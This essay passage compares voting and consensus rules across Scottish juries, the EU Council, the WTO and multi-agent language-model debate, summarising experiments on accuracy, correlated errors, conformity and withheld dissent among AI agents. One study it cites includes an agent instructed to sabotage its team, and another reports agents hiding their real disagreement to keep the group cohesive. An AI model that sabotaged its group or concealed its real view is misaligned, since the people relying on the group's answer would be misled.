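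Scottish juries do not hang, because they must acquit if too few jurors vote guilty. Until the end of 2025, eight jurors out of fifteen could convict. *Criminal juries and verdicts* (2025), part of a new Scottish act, raised this to ten votes on a jury of 14 or 15 from 1 January 2026. A jury reduced to 13 needs nine votes to convict, and a jury of 12 needs eight. The act also abolished "not proven", a second form of acquittal, despite objections from the Law Society of Scotland (*Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition*, 2025). The bill originally proposed smaller juries too, according to the Scottish Government's *Abolishing the not proven verdict and jury reforms*.

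Suppose each of fifteen jurors independently judges correctly 70 per cent of the time. If conviction requires eight votes, the jury convicts 5 per cent of innocent defendants and acquits 5 per cent of guilty ones. If it requires ten, the jury convicts only 0.4 per cent of the innocent but acquits 28 per cent of the guilty. Scotland avoids the cost of retrials under either threshold.

Before the reform, the Scottish Government commissioned a study of 64 mock juries with 969 members, published in 2019. Rachel Ormston and colleagues showed each jury a filmed rape or assault trial and varied the jury's size, the verdicts available and whether the jury needed a simple majority or unanimity. The results suggested that requiring unanimity would make jurors more likely to favour acquittal and lead more of them to switch to the majority's view. The study did not test the two-thirds rule that Scotland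 chose, so the effect of that rule is still uncertain. The Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* mentions new measures to allow more detailed research into how real juries deliberate, which could eventually help to settle the question.

### Vetoes in the European Union

The Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, decides most laws by qualified majority. At least 55 per cent of member states, currently 15 of 27, must agree and together represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Decisions on foreign policy and taxation generally require unanimity.

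Heiner Schulz and Thomas König (2000) measured how long proposals from the 1980s and 1990s took to become law. Decisions were faster where ministers could decide by qualified majority and slower where the European Parliament had a larger role. Jonathan Golub reached a similar conclusion in 2007 with a method that allows a factor's influence to change while a proposal is pending. But governments kept their vetoes over the subjects they cared about most, and proposals on those subjects might have taken longer under any rule.

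Ministers also seldom outvote each other, even when the rules allow it. Dorothee Heisenberg (2005) found that the Council made about four-fifths of its decisions between 1994 and 2002 without recorded dissent. Much of the gain in speed therefore probably comes from the possibility of a vote, because a government that expects to lose has a reason to settle early. Under unanimity, a government can hold out for a concession, which the students in Blinder and Morgan's experiment had no reason to do.

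The European Commission complained about national vetoes in 2001 and still argues that unanimity will be "even more difficult to reach in a larger Union" (European Commission, 2026). If each government independently had a 2 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, 27 governments would all agree 58 per cent of the time, and 35 would all agree 49 per cent of the time. In practice, objections are not independent because governments influence each other, and some governments object far more often than others.

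In September 2026, eleven governments, including those of France, Germany and Spain, asked the EU's foreign policy chief to explore wider use of qualified majority voting. Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* quotes their warning that the EU might otherwise "have legitimacy but no strength". They still wanted to seek consensus where possible, and proposed more use of constructive abstention, which lets a government stand aside without blocking the others. They also asked governments not to link foreign policy decisions to unrelated disputes.

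The following month, the Commission proposed qualified majority voting for sanctions and some steps in admitting new members, with safeguards for states' essential interests. According to Albanian Daily News' *EU Roadmap for a Larger Union* (2026), the final decision to admit a country would still require unanimity. The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026) reports that the Commission also wants future accession treaties to allow a state's voting rights to be suspended in the most serious cases, which might reduce new members' power to obstruct.

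The EU treaties already let national leaders extend majority voting in foreign policy, except on military matters, but only if all of them agree, so any government that wants to keep its veto can block the change. Fakhurdinova, Tkachuk and Molotai (2026), in *Future of the European Union*, found no consensus on the change among the member states. The pressure for it may also ease now that Viktor Orbán, whose Hungarian government had repeatedly blocked joint decisions, lost power in the April 2026 election.

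Some governments can go ahead without the others. Agence Europe reports that the EU used a procedure called enhanced cooperation when it lacked unanimity for a €90 billion loan to Ukraine. This works for a loan because the willing states can supply the money, but it would work less well for trade sanctions, since goods could still enter the single market through a state that had stayed out.

The Centre for European Reform sees drawbacks in ending unanimity in the EU. A state that often loses votes on sensitive subjects might turn against the EU, and a group that includes large states can still block decisions that need a qualified majority. Majority voting would mainly help when only a few governments object.

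### Consensus at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization's founding treaty allows members to vote when they can't reach consensus, but they almost never vote. The global trade talks that began in Doha in 2001 never produced the broad agreement their organisers wanted. In the organisation's first thirty years, members concluded two new agreements meant to cover everyone, one on customs procedures and one on fishing subsidies. Blocking can also disable an existing institution. By December 2019 the United States had stopped so many appointments to the organisation's appeals body that the body could no longer hear new cases.

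Some members have responded by negotiating *plurilateral* agreements, which bind only those who join. Other members can still object to adding such an agreement to the organisation's rules, as they did with electronic commerce in 2025. In October 2026 the United States criticised the organisation's head for accepting the deposit of that agreement, while the EU defended her right to do so, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

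Countries that object to these agreements are sometimes willing to join them. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) points out that the African, Caribbean and Pacific group says nothing positive about them in the reform talks, although two-thirds of its members have joined one on investment. The WTO (2026) reported that members discussed proposals from China, India and the United Kingdom on the role of plurilateral initiatives the same month. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) judged that the talks had produced many ideas but so far little prospect of agreement.

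Under simple majority rule, with one vote each, 84 of the 166 members could adopt a rule that the largest economies opposed, but the organisation has little power to make a large economy obey. A decision that China or the United States ignored might be worse than no decision.

### Sticking to what one has approved

That argument assumes that people, or governments, are more willing to keep to decisions they have agreed to. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2018) tested this in *Beyond Outcomes* with 90 students in Cyprus. Groups of three had to choose a number from 1 to 100, and each member earned more the closer the number was to their own target. Half the students used a rule that encouraged them to exaggerate their differences, and the other half used one that encouraged them to approve the result.

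Under the first rule, each member named a number and the group took the average. Suppose the targets are 20, 40 and 90 and, for simplicity, the scale starts at zero. The member at 20 names 0 to pull the average down, the member at 90 names 100 to pull it up, and the member at 40 names 20. The average is 40, which nobody named.

Under the second rule, each member approved a range of numbers, each number in a range received one vote, and the group took the median of all the votes. If the same members approve 0 to 40, 0 to 60 and 40 to 100, the median is again 40, but now all three have approved it. In the experiment, about 80 per cent of members' ranges included the result. The two rules produced similar results for groups with the same targets, so any later difference in members' attitudes was unlikely to come from the decisions themselves.

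The students then had an unexpected chance to replace each decision. Every member proposed a new number, and the computer picked one of the three at random. A member who cared only about money would have proposed their own target. Students did so 65 per cent of the time after using the averaging rule but only 41 per cent of the time after using the approval rule. On average, their proposals gave the original decision a weight of about 10 per cent after averaging and 30 per cent after approval.

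It mattered whether members had themselves voted for something close to the result, but whether others had done so made no clear difference. Louis and colleagues suggest that people like to stay consistent with their own votes. In *The Virtuous Cycle of Agreement* (2022), the same three economists found that procedures encouraging consensus also left members' preferences closer together.

Neither rule was majority rule or unanimity, and the members did not discuss their reasons. But the result suggests that the four losers in a 5 to 4 vote would have less reason to stand by the decision, because they never approved it. A unanimous vote gives all nine members a reason to stand by the decision, even if some voted for it only to end the meeting.

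In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger and colleagues found that consensus groups were happier with their decisions but made worse recommendations than groups told to argue opposing cases or appoint a devil's advocate. Majority votes can also build support. Louis and colleagues cite an experiment by Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman in which a policy increased cooperation more when participants had chosen it democratically than when it was imposed on them.

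### Are slower decisions better carried out?

Seeking consensus can save time overall if it prevents a later dispute. For example, if seeking consensus adds three months to a decision and a lawsuit would delay the work by 18 months, it is faster on average only if it reduces the chance of a lawsuit by at least 17 percentage points (3/18).

Some evidence suggests that consent can make that much difference. Craig McEwen and Richard Maiman compared small-claims cases in Maine that the parties settled through mediation with cases that a judge decided. Defendants paid in full in about 71 per cent of the mediated cases and 34 per cent of the others. People who agree to settle may be more willing to pay anyway, although a difference remained after McEwen and Maiman allowed for other features of the cases. Losing in front of a judge also differs from losing a vote one took part in.

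A closer comparison is the EU's decision in September 2015, when ministers voted by qualified majority to relocate 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against. Hungary took nobody, and the Czech Republic and Slovakia each took fewer than 20 people. But Romania took several hundred, while Poland, which had voted for the plan, took nobody after a change of government. Opposition in the vote therefore predicted only some of the refusals. A unanimity rule would not have secured the missing places, because the four votes against would have blocked the plan.

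The link is weaker for more routine laws. In 2004 Gerda Falkner and colleagues examined how 15 member states had put six labour directives into effect. Some governments that had opposed a directive in Brussels resisted it again at home. Many other failures to carry out a directive were unrelated to earlier opposition and came from slow administration or disputes about what the directive meant.

Taking part can matter more than reaching consensus. Benjamin Olken (2010) randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose development projects either at the usual meetings, which relatively few people attended, or by a direct vote of all adults. Both methods produced similar projects, but villagers who could vote were much more satisfied and said they were more willing to contribute. The experiment shows that a ballot can win more support than a discussion among a few, but because the vote also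 involved far more people, it can't separate the effect of voting from that of being included.

The most direct test of the claim about time comes from US environmental rules that the government negotiated with the groups they affected, aiming for consensus. Cary Coglianese found in 1997 that negotiation had saved no appreciable time. Agreement also did not reliably keep the rules out of court. Opponents challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules, compared with about a quarter of the Environmental Protection Agency's significant rules in general. Philip Harter, an early advocate of the method, replied that several of the challenges were minor and that Coglianese had measured the time unfairly. The agency also chose which rules to negotiate, and may have picked those it thought most likely to end in court.

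## Voting and consensus among AI agents

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because it chooses its words partly at random. Developers therefore often give one problem to several copies of a model, or to several different models. In *multi-agent debate*, these *agents* read one another's answers and may revise their own. The system still has to return a single answer, so it needs a decision rule, as a committee does. In 20.6 per cent of the cases counted in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of debate systems, the agents debate until they all agree.

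*Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes a system in practical use that runs experiments to improve how a search service ranks its results. Three models from different developers decide which idea to try next and whether to keep a code change, and each gives an answer and a reason. A human scientist settles disagreements about direction. The paper calls this a "consensus protocol", but the models answer independently and the majority answer wins.

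### One question under two protocols

In discussions published in *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), three agents used a short passage to answer which local choir had sung at the Guildhall, a concert hall in Southampton. Each agent played an expert, such as a choir conductor. The expected answer was the Southampton Philharmonic Choir.

Under *simple voting*, the agents talk for three rounds, write down their final answers and vote for one of those answers. The first agent proposed the Philharmonic Choir, which the passage listed among the hall's performers, and the other two agreed in every round. The choir conductor then wrote down the Southampton Choral Society as its final answer but voted for the Philharmonic Choir, which won 3 to 0.

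Under *majority consensus*, each agent says whether it agrees with the solution so far, and the discussion ends once more than half do. This time the first agent proposed the Choral Society, claiming to have searched the archives. The choir conductor agreed and claimed to have shared the stage with it. Since two of the three agents agreed, the discussion ended after two messages.

The example can't show which protocol is more accurate, because the passage printed with the consensus discussion leaves out the Philharmonic Choir, so the agents could not have found the expected answer there. But it shows that "consensus" here can require no more votes than majority rule. The difference is that agents using the consensus protocol work on one draft until enough of them accept it, while those using the voting protocol keep several answers open until the end.

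### Direct comparisons

*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is the newest direct comparison. Three agents judged whether articles of Japanese law supported a statement, for example that a guardian may cancel an adult ward's purchase of daily necessities. The consensus protocol required unanimity but accepted a two-thirds majority if time ran out. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The number before the "B" in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

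| Model | One agent | Three independent answers, then a vote | Discussion, then a vote | Discussion until consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 71.9 | 73.1 | 68.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6 | 83.0 | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9 | 80.7 | 84.8 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 90.0 | 85.2 | 88.6 |

Voting after discussion did better than consensus with the two smaller models and worse with the two larger ones. Nguyen and colleagues think that small models accept a flawed answer too readily when they have to agree, while larger ones correct each other. That is plausible, but the gaps are only roughly six to eleven of the 264 questions, and the comparison covers only four models. For the weakest and strongest models, voting without discussion did better than either protocol.

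Kaesberg and colleagues had found a different pattern with Llama 3, a model from 2024. They compared four voting methods with consensus at three thresholds and kept everything else the same. With the 8B version, consensus did better than voting by 2.8 percentage points on three knowledge tests, but voting did better by 13.2 points on three reasoning tests.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks. Much of it comes from a set of murder mysteries, on which voting scored 54.8 per cent and consensus 28.4. According to the paper's appendix, the small model had failed to follow the instructions in the consensus discussions. The 70B version followed them, and scored 60.9 per cent with consensus and 59.6 with voting. With the larger model, voting's lead across all three reasoning tests shrank to 4.4 points, nearly all of it from one reading test, and the lead for consensus on knowledge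 shrank to 0.7 points.

Consensus groups also finished sooner, after 1.42 rounds on average compared with 3.38 for voting. People are usually expected to decide faster by voting, but the experimenters did not let agents vote before the third round. Under one voting method, agents could approve as many answers as they liked, and they approved so many that 59 per cent of discussions on one test ended without a winner.

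### What discussion adds to a vote

Debate uses more computation than a single answer, so a fair test gives voting the same amount. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) did this with 23 small models. It compared a debate among three agents over three rounds, which produces nine answers, with a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three tests that left room for improvement, but it had no advantage over the majority vote.

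Reading other agents' answers can lower accuracy. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of one 7B model scored 60.7 per cent on hard questions after debating and 66.7 per cent after revising their own answers alone. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), by contrast, debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

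These results support the argument in *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) that voting accounts for most of debate's apparent gains. Choi, Zhu and Li gave seven tests to groups of five agents. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1 per cent, the best form of debate 73.8, and a vote without discussion 76.9. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4. Voting's lead over debate with Qwen depends heavily on an arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99 per cent and no form of debate scored more than 84. Without that test, the best form of debate and the vote tie at about 73 per cent.

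Choi and colleagues also offer a theory of why discussion adds so little. Picture an agent's answer as a draw from an urn with seven balls for the right answer and three for the wrong one. The agent sees five answers from agents like itself, adds a matching ball for each and draws again. On average 3.5 of the five answers are right, so the expected share of right balls is

(7 + 3.5) / (10 + 5) = 0.7

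which is where it started. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*: particular groups drift towards the truth or away from it, but the average stays put. A majority vote among five such agents, by contrast, is right 84 per cent of the time if they answer independently.

The theory assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them. If one agent can prove its answer and the others can follow the proof, their average accuracy should rise, so the theorem can't show that discussion is useless. The stronger evidence against discussion is that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round. When the researchers stopped agents from abandoning right answers, Qwen's accuracy rose to as much as 84 per cent. This remedy requires already knowing the answers, but it shows that the groups had been finding right answers and then abandoning them.

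### Copies make the same mistakes

Voting works best when errors are independent, as Condorcet's theorem assumes. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to get the same questions wrong, as different models often do. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

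*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth, judged by how much its vote share varies. If n voters have errors with correlation γ, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

With a correlation of 0.1, nine voters count as five independent ones, and a thousand count as about ten. At about 0.44, nine count as two, as in the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which studied a panel of models used to judge 1,000 items. Some of this correlation arises because hard items are hard for every voter, so the paper compares the panel with simulated voters that share only this difficulty.

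Voting can still improve accuracy when agents' errors are correlated. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. On 80 of them each copy is right 70 per cent of the time, and on the other 20 a misconception makes each copy right only 20 per cent of the time. One copy gets 60 right on average. A majority vote among very many copies gets 80 right because it removes the random slips, but adding more copies will not correct the other 20. Voting may have done so well on arithmetic because many errors there are probably random slips.

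Shared errors also affect how many votes a group should require. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 models to choose thresholds for cases where wrongly accepting something and wrongly rejecting it are not equally harmful. A threshold calculated for independent voters may be wrong for a panel of models.

### When agents withhold dissent

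Discussion can do something that more votes cannot, which is to rescue a group whose majority starts out wrong. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when this should happen. Their model uses three rates:

- *c* is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- *a* is how often its private answer then changes as well.
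- *γ* is how much more often open disagreement corrects agents than misleads them.

When nearly everyone is wrong, the few agents with the right answer multiply in each round by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

This is above 1, and the minority grows, only if c is below γ / (γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the limit is about 0.55, so the group can recover if agents withhold their dissent less than about 55 per cent of the time.

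Mansuri and colleagues tested this on nine models with hidden-profile tasks, in which agents can find the best option only by pooling facts they hold separately. They told some agents to answer honestly and others to value cohesion. Agents told to value cohesion withheld more dissent, and discussion helped less the further withholding rose above the limit. The group's answer was always the most common one, so these effects came from the norm rather than the counting rule. This matches the finding that human groups decide better with a norm of critical thinking than with a norm of agreement.

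Models that reason at length before answering withheld dissent less often, but they more often changed their private answers to match the majority's. They also tended to share only evidence that supported their own answers. Turning the reasoning off made discussion more useful.

These agents could send only a recommendation and at most one fact per round, so they had little chance to argue. Each agent's "private answer" was its reply to a separate question that promised secrecy, and that reply may not show what the model would otherwise have concluded. The pattern was unclear on one of the three outside tests.

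### Which human findings carry over

Groups of AI agents, like groups of people, often fail to pool facts that are held separately. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) wrote 65 hidden-profile tasks and tested 15 models on them. Groups were right 30.1 per cent of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7 per cent of the time. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes the other two destinations look better. But one agent knows that the river is almost up to the bridge on the way to the second destination, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. The remaining two hold the facts that rule out the tunnel to the third.

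People also did three of these tasks. Discussion raised their accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent, compared with 60.4 per cent for people who had every fact. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent when it had every fact. Discussion closed about half the gap to full-information accuracy for people and less than a third for GPT-4.1.

The cause may differ between human groups and AI agents, however. In the experiment on choosing a city for a sporting event, many human groups heard enough facts to choose well and still chose badly. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts at the start, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent, so these agents could use the facts once they had them. Accuracy reached 80 per cent under a milder procedure, in which agents exchanged facts and doubts about the leading option, then summarised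 the evidence and voted. How agents shared their facts during discussion mattered far more here than the choice between voting and consensus did in the direct comparisons.

AI agents also conform to majorities, and seem to do so more than people. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human text chats about the Wason card task with discussions among three agents. Both kinds of group outperformed their average member more often than they outperformed their best one. But the agents followed majorities more than the people did, mentioned fewer of the cards that only one member had picked, and settled earlier. When all three agents started with the right answer, their average score fell by 10.5 points during the discussion. Conformity alone can't explain this drop, because there was no wrong majority to follow at the start.

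AI agents defer to experts less reliably than people do. In earlier research, groups of people usually matched an expert's performance once they knew who the expert was. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave one of four agents NASA's reasoning for the moon survival exercise and told the others which agent was the expert. The group's error was still 82 per cent larger than the expert's alone, because the others kept proposing compromises. This tendency to compromise also protected groups from a member told to sabotage them.

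Those agents were small models from 2024. Pappu and colleagues also tested stronger models on five standard benchmarks and told each team which member was best suited to each question. Those teams beat the best single model on four of the five. The losses of 6 to 41 per cent that the paper emphasises are for teams without this help, compared with an ideal team that always picks a member with the right answer.

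A person may give in because a meeting has run late, but an agent's designer decides how many rounds of discussion to pay for. In experiments by Kaesberg et al. and Nguyen et al., accuracy tended to fall as rounds increased, while adding agents helped slightly. Larger groups did worse in the hidden-profile tasks, where each extra agent held facts that the others lacked.

Winning support for a decision is a weak reason to seek consensus among AI agents, since an outvoted agent won't sue or cut next year's budget. It could become a stronger reason if agents bargained on behalf of people with opposing interests. Most of these experiments gave all the agents the same goal, but in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents in a network preferred different colours and had to agree on one. In one version of the experiment, even a model that readily followed its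 neighbours' majority reached full agreement in only 18 of 30 runs, because clusters of neighbours can each settle on their own colour.

### Debate before neutral judges

Lawless recommends that teams of humans and machines copy the adversarial methods of free societies, in which opposing sides argue and neutral parties decide. The supporting evidence comes from cases in which people did all the arguing and judging, such as courtrooms, the dispute over the Savannah River waste tanks, and the investigation of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. In the Uber case, a police chief blamed the pedestrian, others blamed the software, and the National Transportation Safety Board finally blamed the company for disconnecting the car's emergency brakes.

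Debate systems with a separate judge already exist and make up 13.4 per cent of the count in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*. A test of Lawless's proposal would need a judge trained differently from the debaters, because a judge copied from the same model would probably share their mistakes.
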